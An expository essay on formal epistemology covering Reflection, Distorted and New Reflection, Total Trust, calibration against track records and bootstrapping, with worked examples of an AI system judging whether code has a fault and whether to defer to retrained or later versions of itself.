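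A system's present beliefs can reasonably differ from its expected later beliefs even if it isn't sure that its updating will go wrong. Suppose the system in the program case thinks there is a 10% chance that it will misread the test log and end up at 0.75 whatever the result, and that otherwise it will conditionalize as before. Its probability of ending at 0.75 is now 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46, and its probability that it will end there and the program has a fault is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32. Given a later credence of 0.75, its present credence in a fault should therefore be 0.32/0.46, or about 0.70. Its expected later credence is 0.525, slightly above its present 0.5. These results hold even if the system goes on to read the log correctly.

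Unclear evidence causes a different problem, because the agent may conditionalize correctly on what it learns without being able to tell exactly what that is. Suppose a program has stopped at stage 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and the system has only a blurred screenshot of the progress bar, which lets it rule out any stage more than one step from the true one. The system is left with stages 1 and 2 if the program stopped at stage 1, with stages 2 and 3 if it stopped at stage 3, and with all three if it stopped at stage 2. Its later credence in stage 2 will then be ½ if the program stopped at stage 1 or 3, but only ⅓ if it stopped at stage 2. Conditional on its later credence being ½, the system should now be certain that the program did not stop at stage 2. The average later credence is 4/9, although the present one is ⅓.

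These three bodies of evidence overlap, so they don't form a partition. A system that knew which of them it had could work out the stage exactly. Reflection also fails if the system might learn something false, for example from a forged log.

Some apparent counterexamples fail. Luc Bovens describes a scientist in a small town who believes she has made a major discovery, but knows that most scientists like her come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. According to Briggs, she should lower her confidence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, as long as she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. Similarly, a system that has found an apparent fault and knows that careful testing refutes most such findings should lower its credence before the test.

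### Elga's and Briggs's repairs

One repair restricts Reflection to agents that meet the conditions. Briggs's Qualified Reflection applies only to an agent that is certain it will conditionalize on true evidence. She proves it from the rules of probability plus some idealising assumptions, including that the agent knows its own credences. But almost no real agent is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence, and the principle gives no guidance to an agent with even a slight doubt.

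Elga also thinks that restricting Reflection gives up too much. A later opinion can still be informative when the later self has forgotten something, so the agent should correct for what is missing. He calls an advisor whose judgment one trusts completely, but who lacks some of one's information, a guru. If $X$ is the information the agent has now and its later self will lack, the rule for treating a later self as a guru is

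$$P_0(A \mid P_1 = P') = P'(A \mid X).$$

The diner expects her later credence in spaghetti to be 0.10. But her later credence *given that she saw and tasted spaghetti at that dinner* would be close to 1, and she should use that number now. The waiting passenger needs a further correction. Her present credence should match what she expects to believe in 55 minutes, given that exactly 55 minutes have passed.

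The guru rule corrects for missing information but not for bad judgment, so it doesn't help with LSQ. Elga thinks complete trust in anyone's judgment is rarely justified. For example, if his weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she was crazy.

Briggs's Distorted Reflection allows for bad judgment by subtracting a correction:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r - D_r.$$

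The term $D_r$ is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of $r$ to be too high. To calculate it, list the bodies of evidence $B$ that the agent might have when its credence is $r$, and let $W$ stand for having one of them together with that credence. Then

$$D_r = \sum_W \bigl[r - P_0(A \mid W)\bigr]\,\frac{P_0(W)}{P_0(P_1(A) = r)}.$$

The bracket is the size of the error in each case, and the fraction is the probability of that case given that the later credence is $r$. If the agent expects its later credence to be too low, $D_r$ is negative.

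Briggs discusses Maher's example of a magician named Persi. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that if he reports heads, you will be certain of heads. The probability that such a report is correct is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, because half of his guesses are right. So the correction $D_1$ is 0.05, and given that you will be certain of heads, your credence in heads now should be 0.95. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, the later credence is unrelated to whether you can fly. The correction is then 0.99 minus your present credence, which leaves your present credence unchanged.

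The expected drift is the average of the corrections, weighted by the probability of each later credence. For the system that might misread its log, $D_{0.75}$ is about 0.054 and $D_{1/3}$ is zero, so the expected drift is 0.46 × 0.054 ≈ 0.025 upward, as found above. The overreacting system had zero drift because its corrections, +0.2 at 0.9 and −0.2 at 0.1, averaged to zero.

Distorted Reflection holds for any agent with coherent credences, because it follows from the definition of $D_r$. Like Bayes' theorem, it is useful because it breaks a hard quantity into easier ones, but someone still has to estimate them. A small $D_r$ doesn't show that the later self is reliable. Briggs points out that $D_r$ can be near zero because the agent expects large errors but has no idea in which direction.

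### Applying the conditions to an AI system

An assessor usually can't list the propositions that a neural network might learn, but a result in *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) makes the list less important. Huttegger proves that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning if and only if the prior and posteriors satisfy a general form of Reflection. If they don't, the shift can't be explained as conditioning, even on hidden evidence. Satisfying the condition shows only that such an explanation exists, since the system may have arrived at its credences in some other way.

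Suppose the test has crashed, raising the system's credence in a fault to 0.75. An error trace then points to the test script, and the system judges this trace three times as likely without a fault as with one. Its odds of a fault fall from 3:1 to 1:1, a credence of 0.5. If truncation later removes the trace from its context but leaves the crash report, its credence will return to 0.75 because it has lost information, even if it reasons perfectly from what remains.

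The guru rule gives the right answer here because the later credence in a fault, conditional on the trace, is 0.5. An assessor would see the system's confidence jump when the trace leaves the context and fall when someone restores it. Saving the trace in the system's notes would prevent this if the later system has reason to trust those notes. Otherwise, it faces the same problem as the traveller in Shangri-La.

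A system that is going to be retrained can't assume that it will update by conditionalization. Training changes a model's parameters to improve its score on some objective, and the result may differ from what the old model would have believed after learning the new data. The old model also usually can't be certain what the training will do. Spohn lists brainwashing among the changes that can leave a later self worse informed, and retraining could have that effect or could leave the system better informed.

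Briggs discusses a human version of this problem. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where the professors think people may choose what to believe, and she expects that studying there would make her a theist. She could see that change as a corruption of her standards, as a way to appreciate evidence she had been missing, or as some of both. She should defer to her later belief only if she is sure that the change would be purely educational and that she will still conditionalize on true evidence.

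An assessor who gave the old and new models the same code would see different credences, but couldn't tell from the difference alone which model to trust. Testing both models on programs whose faults are already known would help. Suppose sixty of a hundred programs have a fault, and the old model gave each program a 0.6 chance of having one, while the new model gives each 0.8. The new model has learned nothing that separates the faulty programs from the others, and its credences are 0.2 too high. If it instead gave higher credences to the sixty faulty programs and lower ones to the other forty, it would have learned something useful.

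**Longer reasoning.** A system that only thinks for longer keeps all its information and receives no new evidence from outside. As with Einstein and Mercury's orbit, conditionalization can't account for the change in its credences, so the derivation doesn't apply. *Reflective Bayesianism*, a forum post, argues that an agent can still rationally prefer another set of probabilities to its own without knowing what they are. For example, it can prefer the probabilities that an accurate factoring algorithm would produce.

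Suppose the system has a credence of 0.2 that 8,051 is prime and plans to search for factors. It assigns probability 0.2 to ending with credence 1 and 0.8 to ending with credence 0, so its expected later credence is also 0.2. It can satisfy Reflection by treating the search result as evidence. But a credence of 0.2 in a false statement of arithmetic violates the rules of probability that the derivation used, so trust in a later self that knows more logic needs a separate justification.

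An assessor would see the system's credence change while the code and the model stayed the same, as should happen when reasoning succeeds. It would be more worrying if the system's confidence in its first answer rose with every extra page of reasoning, whether or not that answer was correct. Someone could then predict the rise in advance, so the system should discount its later confidence.

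## Choosing a weaker principle when the system doubts itself

Reflection has a different problem when the expert is modest, meaning that it isn't certain it is the expert. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, describes a perfectly rational pilot called Bill. Ground control warns Bill that he will very probably soon be short of oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. In fact, his oxygen stays normal. Bill's credences are then the ones he should have, but he would be overconfident if he were certain of this. A language model that often misreads code is in a similar position when it reads some code correctly.

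### Why Reflection collapses

Suppose Alice has hired two reviewers, Bob and Carol, and wants to defer to the better judge of programs, whom she calls the expert. She doesn't know which of them that is. Bob's credence that he is the expert is 0.8, and his credence that Carol is the expert is 0.2. According to probability theory, Alice's credence that Bob is the expert, given that he is, must be 1. But Reflection requires her to adopt Bob's credences on that supposition, and his credence that he is the expert is only 0.8.

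In symbols, let $\pi$ be Alice's credence function, $P$ the expert's (whoever that is) and $\rho$ Bob's. Applied to whole credence functions, Reflection requires $\pi(A \mid P = \rho) = \rho(A)$ for every proposition $A$. If $A$ is the proposition that $P = \rho$, this gives

$$1 = \pi(P = \rho \mid P = \rho) = \rho(P = \rho) = 0.8.$$

The same contradiction would arise if Bob were 99.9% sure of himself. Elga proves that any agent who obeys Reflection must be certain that the expert has no doubt about being the expert. If the expert is the set of credences that a system ought to have on its evidence, Reflection requires the system to be certain that it ought to be certain which credences those are, which rules out Bill's reasonable doubt.

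### New Reflection and the unmarked clock

Ned Hall and David Lewis proposed a repair in 1994, for deference to objective chances. On some views, the chances depend on everything that ever happens, so today's chances can give some probability to a future that would have made today's chances different. Chances of that kind are modest experts. The repaired principle, New Reflection, is

$$\pi(A \mid P = \rho) = \rho(A \mid P = \rho).$$

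When the agent learns which function is the expert's, it adopts that function's credences conditional on its being the expert's. Elga motivates this with a panel of purported experts, Cassandra, Merlin and Sherlock. Sherlock may not know that he is the true expert, so someone who supposes that he is should adopt the credences he would have if he knew it too. The guru rule corrects for information that an advisor lacks in much the same way. The contradiction disappears because Bob's credence that he is the expert, given that he is, is 1.

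New Reflection also handles a puzzle that Timothy Williamson devised and David Christensen and Elga adapted. An unmarked clock has a minute hand that moves in one-minute jumps. To simplify Elga's numbers, suppose a viewer should always divide her credence equally between the true minute and its two neighbours. The hand is at 17. Let $H$ be the proposition that it is at 16, 17 or 18. The viewer should be certain of $H$. But she should also think it 2/3 likely that the hand is at 16 or 18, and in either case the right credence in $H$ would be only 2/3. She therefore thinks that her confidence in $H$ is probably too high and definitely not too low.

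That sounds irrational. Elga compares her with Pangloss, who is 99% confident that some peace talks will succeed, although he thinks he is often overconfident about good outcomes and never underconfident. Reflection rules out both of their credences. Under Reflection, the viewer's credence in $H$ would be the average of the credences she thinks might be right, which is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 7/9. New Reflection lets her remain certain of $H$, because if the right credences are the ones for 18, then the hand is at 18 and $H$ is true, and the same goes for 16 and 17. This reasoning does not support Pangloss's confidence, since learning that he should have been less confident would not be evidence that the talks will succeed. The blurred progress bar in the previous section has the same structure as the clock.

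McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, replies that Christensen's and Elga's criticisms fail because ideal agents are subject only to random error, not systematic error. Even if this answers the clock objection to Reflection, it doesn't remove the contradiction in Bob's case, which requires only that an expert have some doubt about being the expert.

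New Reflection is too weak, as Dorst and colleagues show with an expert who always favors the wrong answer. In the program case, suppose the system gives even odds that there is a fault, and the expert's credence in a fault is 0.2 if there is one and 0.8 if there isn't. If the system learned that the expert's credence was 0.2, it would conclude that there is a fault, and so would the expert if it learned that this was its own credence. Likewise, both would conclude from a credence of 0.8 that there is no fault, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet if the system let this expert choose which side of an even $1 bet to take on whether there is a fault, the system would be certain to lose the dollar. New Reflection constrains what the expert would think after learning its own credences, but barely constrains what it thinks now.

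### Total Trust

A better principle has to allow modesty but rule out that anti-expert. Dorst's *Evidence* finds one by examining why exact credences cause trouble. Suppose you are 50% confident that Imani is the expert and 50% confident that you are, while Imani is certain that she is. If you learn that the expert's credence in "Imani is the expert" is exactly 0.5, then the expert must be you, so the proposition is false. If you learn that the expert's credence is at least 0.7, then the expert must be Imani, so it is true. An exact value can be evidence against a proposition because it rules out higher values. A lower bound rules out only lower values, so it can't be evidence against the proposition as long as the right credence tends to be higher when the proposition is true.

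This suggests a principle that Dorst calls Simple Trust: given that the expert's credence in a proposition is at least $t$, one's own should be at least $t$. Total Trust extends this to estimates of any quantity $X$, such as the number of faults in a program or the payoff of a bet. An estimate here is an average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Writing $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the agent's estimates and $\mathbb{E}$ for the expert's, Total Trust requires

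$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl(X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\bigr) \ge t$$

for every $X$ and $t$. Applying this to $-X$ gives the mirror image, that if the expert's estimate is at most $t$, one's own should be at most $t$.

Dorst and colleagues give a simple example in which Total Trust holds and Reflection fails. The table compares it with the anti-expert.

| | Credence in a fault if there is one | Credence in a fault if there isn't |
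|---|---|---|
| Modest expert | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Anti-expert | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The system again starts with a credence of 0.5 that there is a fault. If it learns that the modest expert's credence in a fault is 0.9, it can infer that there is a fault, so its own credence should be 1, whereas Reflection would require 0.9. To check Total Trust, take any quantity worth $x$ if there is a fault and $y$ if there isn't, and suppose $x$ is larger.

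1. The expert's estimate is $0.9x + 0.1y$ if there is a fault and $0.2x + 0.8y$ if there isn't. The former is higher.
2. If $t$ lies above the lower estimate but no higher than the other, learning that the expert's estimate is at least $t$ reveals that there is a fault. The system's own estimate becomes $x$, which is at least $0.9x + 0.1y$ and so at least $t$.
3. If $t$ is no higher than the lower estimate, the system learns nothing. Its own estimate is $0.5x + 0.5y$, which is higher than the expert's lower estimate and so at least $t$.
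4. If $t$ is above both estimates, the condition never arises.

The same reasoning works for larger $y$. The anti-expert fails immediately, because the probability of a fault is 0 given that its credence in a fault is at least 0.8.

Judging these two experts by the martingale property ranks them in the wrong order. The anti-expert's average credence in a fault is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches the system's current credence. The modest expert's average is 0.55, which is a predictable upward drift. If these were two possible later selves, an assessor who judged them by drift alone would choose the anti-expert, even though it is always wrong.

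Total Trust has to cover quantities as well as propositions. Dorst had conjectured that a version for propositions, strengthened to cover conditional credences, would be enough to make an expert's decisions worth adopting. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample using a computer search. The agent gives three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 respectively. The expert has one of three credence functions and so estimates the bet's value at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, which means it would always accept. The agent trusts the expert about every proposition but expects to lose 0.26 on the bet.

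### Why trust, decisions and accuracy coincide

Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent totally trusts an expert if and only if, for every decision, it would rather let the expert decide than decide using its own current credences. They assume that the expert wants what the agent wants.

The proof that trust leads to delegation is short when there are only two options, $X$ and $Y$. The expert picks $X$ when its estimate of $X - Y$ is at least zero. By Total Trust, the agent also expects $X$ to be at least as good as $Y$ in those cases. When the expert picks $Y$, the agent likewise expects $Y$ to be at least as good as $X$. The agent therefore expects letting the expert choose to be at least as good as always taking $X$ or always taking $Y$. The proof for larger sets of options is longer.

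For the converse, suppose Total Trust fails for some $X$ and $t$, so that the agent's estimate of $X$ is lower than $t$ given that the expert's estimate is at least $t$. Now suppose the choice is between $X$ and a fixed payment slightly below $t$. The expert takes $X$ whenever its estimate is at least $t$, but in those cases the agent expects $X$ to be worth less than the payment. The agent would do better to take the payment than to let the expert choose.

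Total Trust also protects an agent from Dutch books, provided the bookmaker fixes the bets in advance. If the price can depend on the agent's later credence, the agent can still lose money. Suppose a system adopts the modest expert's credences, and a bookmaker then sells it a ticket worth $1 if there is a fault, at the highest price the system will accept. The system pays 90 cents for a winning ticket or 20 cents for a losing one, and loses 5 cents on average. Dorst and colleagues doubt that such losses show irrationality, because the system faces a different bet in each case.

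Their other equivalence concerns accuracy. A scoring rule measures how far an estimate is from the truth, and it is strictly proper if every agent expects its own estimate to score better than any other particular number. Squared error is the best-known example. An agent totally trusts an expert about $X$ if and only if, on every strictly proper rule, it expects the expert's estimate of $X$ to be at least as accurate as its own. (It expects the two to be equally accurate only if it is certain that they are the same.)

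The reason is that each of these rules adds up the cost of bad purchases. If the true value is $x$ and the estimate is $e$, the inaccuracy is

$$\int_{\min(e,x)}^{\max(e,x)} |t - x|\, f(t)\, dt,$$

where $f$ gives a weight to each price $t$. The prices between $e$ and $x$ are the ones at which someone relying on the estimate would wrongly buy $X$ or wrongly refuse it, and $|t - x|$ is the cost of that mistake. If the agent expects the expert to do at least as well at every price, it expects the same under any weights. If it expects the expert to do worse at some price, a rule that puts nearly all its weight around that price will favor the agent's own estimate.

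Doing better on one scoring rule therefore doesn't show that a later system would make every decision better. Suppose a system's credence in a fault is 0.2, and its later credence will be 1 if there is a fault and 0.4 if there isn't. Its expected Brier score, which is the squared error of a stated probability, is 0.16 now and 0.128 later, so it expects to become more accurate. But whether or not there is a fault, the later system would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is one. At the present credence of 0.2, that purchase loses 10 cents on average.

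The proofs assume a finite number of possibilities, so they do not cover a reasoner that assigns credences to all the sentences of arithmetic. That case needs a separate result.

### What the expert's credences must look like

Dorst and colleagues also work out which experts an agent can totally trust. The agent's own credences must be an average of the credence functions it thinks the expert might have. Each of those functions $P_i$ must in turn be an average of what it would become on learning that it was the expert's, written $\hat{P}_i$, and the other functions it thinks might be the expert's:

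$$P_i = \lambda_{ii}\,\hat{P}_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \lambda_{ij}\,P_j,$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The modest expert's credence of 0.9 is 7/8 of the way from 0.2 to 1, so it is a weighted average of the expert's informed opinion and the opinion it would have if there were no fault. The anti-expert's credence of 0.2 when there is a fault can't be an average of 1 and 0.8, because it is below both.

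One interpretation treats $\hat{P}_i$ as a reasoner's hunch before any self-doubt. The reasoner then moves from this hunch towards the opinions that might be right. Total Trust leaves open how far a good reasoner moves, from keeping the hunch in full to fully adopting an opinion that every candidate shares. Reflection allows only the extremes, a weight of 1 or 0 on the hunch.

It can be hard to tell by eye whether an expert meets this condition. Suppose a fault is in one of three files, and the expert's credences are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it is in file 1 and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if it is in file 3. If the expert's credences are (5/16, 8/16, 3/16) when the fault is in file 2, an agent that thinks the fault is equally likely to be in each file can totally trust the expert. If they are (6/16, 8/16, 2/16) instead, no agent that takes all three possibilities seriously can totally trust it.

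### Trust on some questions only

So far we have assumed that you trust the expert about everything. Most trust is local, meaning it covers only some questions, and local trust can be weaker than Reflection even when the expert has no self-doubt. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow, and a forecaster will give one of four forecasts.

| Her forecast | Your probability that she gives it | Your probability of rain if she does |
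|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

You don't reflect this forecaster, because on hearing a forecast of 0.75 you would move to 0.70. But you do totally trust her about rain. Given that her forecast is at least 0.75, your probability of rain is (0.06 + 0.21)/0.36 = 0.75, because her forecasts of 1 make up for her slight overconfidence at 0.75. The condition also holds at the other thresholds.

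The difference matters for decisions. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 72 cents. Without hearing the forecast, you would refuse the ticket. The forecaster would buy it if her forecast were 0.75 or 1, and you expect her to gain about 1.1 cents on average, so you should let her decide. You would do better still to hear her forecast and decide for yourself, buying only if it is 1, for an average gain of about 1.7 cents. If you reflected her, you could not improve on her forecast in this way.

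For questions with many possible answers, Dorst and colleagues show that an agent who prefers the expert's decisions also totally trusts the expert's estimates. They conjecture the converse but do not prove it.

### Delegating every decision or only some

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study the difference between delegating every decision to an AI system and delegating only some. In one of their examples, a person has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, and the system's credence will be either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the system is so underconfident that a credence of 0.6 means it will certainly rain and a credence of 0.4 means it certainly won't. Her only decision will be whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know.

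She should let the system decide, whatever the price. Between 40 and 60 cents, it buys only when the ticket will win. At any other price, it makes the same choice she would have made. Yet she would disagree with some of its choices if she knew its credence. At 90 cents, for example, the system refuses to buy even when its credence is 0.6, but she would want to buy if she knew that.

Another ticket also costs 90 cents, but its seller cancels the sale unless the system's credence is 0.6. She would buy this ticket, because it can only win. The system would refuse it, so she should no longer delegate every decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove a similar general result for cases where the decisions are varied enough and the system is certain of its own beliefs and goals. Universal delegation then requires the system to share every strict preference between acts that the person would have after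 learning those beliefs and goals. A system that defers to another pass of the same model can often assume shared goals. It has less reason to assume them when it defers to a retrained successor, since retraining can change goals as well as beliefs.

Delegating a limited set of decisions can make sense even when goals differ. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a delegate may also have better options, which they call greater reach. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, and each opens a box only if they don't expect to lose by it. Alice can choose from three boxes, and Bob can choose from those three and two better ones. A randomly chosen box is worth about 0.67 to Alice and 1.9 to Bob, so Alice could pay Bob a modest fee to choose for her and still gain. Greater reach can also do harm if the extra options are worse. A system deciding whether to wait until it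 can run the code has to consider what options it will have then, as well as how accurate it will be.

These results assume that both parties are Bayesians who maximize expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true of neural networks. They regard the universal delegation theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty, since opaque systems should be harder to trust than transparent ones.

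### Ranking several outputs

A system choosing between several of its own outputs might rank them by how much it trusts each one. One agent endorses another's answer if it would adopt that answer on learning it. This is Reflection restricted to a particular question and extended to choices as well as credences. It suggests ranking one source above another if the system would still adopt the first source's answer after learning the second's.

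The resulting ranking need not be transitive. Suppose a program is equally likely to have a fault or not, and a system has three outputs about it. The first is a quick reading, which gives the right verdict 75% of the time. The second is a careful reading, which gives the right verdict 99% of the time and whose errors are independent of the quick reading's. The third is a checker, which reports only whether the careful reading was wrong and is always right.

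- The quick reading ranks above the checker. Without the careful verdict, the checker's report reveals nothing about the program, so the system should follow the quick reading whatever the checker reports.
- The careful reading ranks above the quick one. If they disagree, the careful reading is much more likely to be right.
- The careful reading does not rank above the checker. Once in a hundred times the checker reports an error, and the system should then reverse the careful verdict.

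Together, the checker and the careful reading always show whether there is a fault, although an assessor who tested each output separately would conclude that the checker was useless for finding faults. The value of a self-assessment can therefore depend on which other outputs the system still has.

### When the expert is the system itself

The expert can also be the credence function that the system's own evidence supports. The system might assign a fault a probability of 0.7 while being unsure whether the code supports that number. Reflection forbids this doubt, while New Reflection allows it along with something much stranger.

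Dorst imagines two people, Sybil and Phan, who have the same evidence and know that exactly one of them has responded to it correctly. Sybil is 90% confident that it was Phan, and Phan is 90% confident that it was Sybil. Whichever of them is right about the evidence is then wrong about who was right. An AI system with credences like these would be certain that following its evidence would lead it to the wrong answer. Dorst argues that no theory of rationality should allow this, because it would leave an agent with no reason to follow its evidence. (A system can also become an anti-expert because its answer changes the facts, which is a separate problem.)

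Total Trust allows self-doubt but limits it. If the system is at least $s$ confident that it ought to be at least $t$ confident of something, it must be at least $s \times t$ confident of it. For example, a system that is 90% sure it should be at least 90% confident of a fault must be at least 81% confident of the fault. If it is only 10% confident of the fault, its credence that it should be at least 90% confident can be at most 1/9. If it is 50% confident, that limit rises to 5/9. An assessor could ask a model how confident it is of the fault and how likely it is that it should be at least 90% confident, then check the two answers against this limit, though stated probabilities are not credences.

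Total Trust also implies, controversially, that if an agent ought to be certain of something, it ought to be certain that it ought to be. The viewer of the unmarked clock violates this, since she is certain of $H$ but thinks she probably ought to be only 2/3 confident. She would buy a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if $H$ is true. But she thinks the credences she ought to have would probably lead her to refuse it, so she would rather choose for herself than rely on them. The conflict remains if she is 99% confident instead of certain.

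Dorst concludes that evidence can't have this structure. Anyone who thinks the viewer is reasonable has to accept that an agent can sometimes expect to do better by ignoring the credences its evidence supports. The dispute matters for systems that read blurred images or other imprecise inputs, because their evidence may have the same structure as the viewer's evidence about the clock.

Local trust is a weaker requirement because it covers only certain questions. Even on those, the system can treat an earlier 0.75 as 0.70 if claims it rated 0.75 have turned out true 70% of the time. To do this, it needs something like the forecaster's table for its own outputs, showing how often it gives each answer and how often that answer is right.

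## Setting the weight from the system's track record

Suppose someone checks a system's past verdicts on programs against an answer key. The system gave 200 of the programs a 0.8 probability of having a fault, and 120 of them had one. The natural correction is to read the system's next 0.8 as 0.6, as one would correct a thermometer that always reads a few degrees too high.

### Treating oneself as a measuring instrument

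White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own beliefs as they treat each other's, as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. If so, it seems that nobody can trust their own convictions over someone else's without a prior reason to think themselves more likely to be right, though White argues that the situation may not be as bad as this sounds. An AI system that treated its own answer this way would give it no more weight than another model's unless the two models' records differed.

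The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a simple version of the view, on which an agent's credence in any conclusion it reaches should equal the reliability it expected of itself beforehand. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton reads it correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under this rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton's better reasoning doesn't entitle him to more confidence than Ana. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz proposed assigning the 60% to whichever conclusion the evidence supports. Ana should then be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, but she can't follow this advice because she doesn't know she misread the evidence. A system that has misread some code can't follow it for the same reason.

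Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, uses the agent's degree of confidence as well as its verdict. Her rule needs a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability that a claim is true when the agent has a particular credence in it. If $P$ is the agent's credence function and $PR$ is objective probability, the rule is

$$P\bigl(q \mid P(q) = x \;\wedge\; PR(q \mid P(q) = x) = y\bigr) = y.$$

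In the program case, $x$ is 0.8 and $y$ is 0.6. The rule follows from a variant of David Lewis's Principal Principle, by which an agent should match its credences to what it takes the objective probabilities to be. An agent that knows its credence is 0.8 and that such claims have a 0.6 probability of being true should have a credence of 0.6. The correction can also go upwards. If claims the system rated at 0.7 have been true 90% of the time, it should treat 0.7 as 0.9.

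An agent may have too little evidence to know its curve. Roush considers a pilot who is 99% sure that she has enough fuel, then notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen might have impaired her reasoning. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her 0.99 is right. If it isn't, she has no idea what the right number is, so she uses 0.5, the average of all the possibilities. Her new credence is

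$$0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.745.$$

If she had started at 0.7, the same doubt would have taken her to 0.6, and if she had started at 0.5, she would have stayed there. The second 0.5 in the formula stands for complete ignorance, so a system with even a rough track record should replace it with a better estimate.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that the comparison with instruments can't coherently represent an agent that is rationally unsure what rationality requires and lowers its confidence for that reason. The track record in the program case avoids this difficulty because it concerns how often the answers were true, not whether the reasoning behind them was rational.

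### Which past answers count

The 60% figure is useful only if the next program resembles the 200 in the record. Suppose 100 of them were in Python, where the system was right 90 times, and 100 were in C, where it was right 30 times. Reading every 0.8 as 0.6 would then be much too low for Python and much too high for C. The assessor could divide the record further, by program length or type of fault, but each division leaves fewer cases in each group. The standard error of a 60% figure is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 answers and about 15 with ten.

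The record also depends on how common faults were. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects that matching one's credence to one's expected reliability commits the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. Suppose half of all the programs the assessor checked had faults, and an answer of 0.8 raised the odds of a fault from 1:1 to 3:2, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If only one program in ten has a fault in the next batch, and the system is still 1.5 times as likely to answer 0.8 for a program with a fault as for one without, the odds are 1:9 before the answer and 1:6 after it, so the system should read its 0.8 as about 0.14.

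Roush can accept this, because her calibration curve is specific to a proposition as well as to a person. In one of her examples, two friends work out their shares of an ordinary dinner bill, and one says they owe $500 each. His good record with dinner bills doesn't make that answer likely. But a curve this specific is harder to estimate, since nobody has a track record on a single proposition. In practice, an assessor has to pool similar cases and adjust for the base rate.

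### Corrections that don't sum to 1

Suppose a question has three possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and the system gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the past, answers it gave 0.8 were right 60% of the time, and answers it gave 0.1 were right 10% of the time. Correcting each probability separately gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to only 0.8. A system with these credences would sell three tickets, each paying $1 if a different answer is right, for a total of 80 cents. One ticket has to win, so the system would lose 20 cents whichever answer was right.

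Dividing all three credences by 0.8 would make them sum to 1 again, but it would raise the leading answer to 0.75 and undo most of the correction. If the system gave 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on 200 past questions and the leading answer was right on 120 of them, then one of the two less likely answers was right on the other 80. So 80 of the 400 answers given 0.1 were right, or 20%. The 10% figure must therefore include answers to other questions. For example, the system may have given 0.1 to another 1,600 answers, of which 120 were right, for a total of 200 out of 2,000. For questions like the first 200, the corrected credences are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

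In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Roush replies to the charge of incoherence that her approach represents reliability with a separate function, $PR$. The agent then conditionalizes on what it has learned about that function, and conditionalizing never turns coherent credences into incoherent ones. For this to work in the example, the system has to condition on all three of its numbers together, and the probabilities of the three answers given those numbers must sum to 1.

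However, a record of whole patterns contains far fewer examples of each. If the system rounds to tenths, its credence in a single answer can take 11 values, but its credences in three answers can form 66 patterns. Two hundred questions would supply about three examples of each pattern on average. An assessor can instead fit one simple correction to all the patterns, such as mixing the system's credences with an even split between the answers. Giving the system's own credences a weight of 4/7 turns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the results always sum to 1. The assessor would still need to test whether the same weight suits other patterns.

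Another objection is that the correction never ends. Suppose the system moves from 0.8 to 0.6, but answers of 0.6 have been right only half the time. If it corrects again, it ends up at 0.5. Weatherson similarly demands a reason to correct one's judgments but not one's corrections.

The system has a reason not to correct the corrected 0.6 again using the same record. That record covers programs to which the system gave 0.6 after reading the code. The corrected 0.6 comes from a different procedure, and the programs it applies to had faults 60% of the time. The corrected answers may still be wrong on new programs, and the system can check this by keeping a record of them too. If that record shows no error worth fixing, the system can stop correcting, though it hasn't proved that its latest correction is right.

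### Bootstrapping

All of these corrections relied on an answer key. A system without one may grade its own outputs, which philosophers call "bootstrapping" when people do it. In Jonathan Vogel's example, a driver called Roxanne doesn't know whether her fuel gauge works. She sees that it reads "full", concludes the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she decides the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way.

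Suppose the system grades its 200 verdicts against its own beliefs about the programs. The verdicts state those same beliefs, so it scores 200 out of 200. If it initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely and counted these as real successes, its credence that its next verdict will be right would be 201/202, or 0.995. With the answer key's 120 successes, the same calculation gives 121/202, or 0.60. The perfect score is no evidence of accuracy, because a system that guessed at random would get it too. The score has probability 1 at every level of accuracy, so Bayes' rule leaves the system's estimate of its accuracy unchanged.

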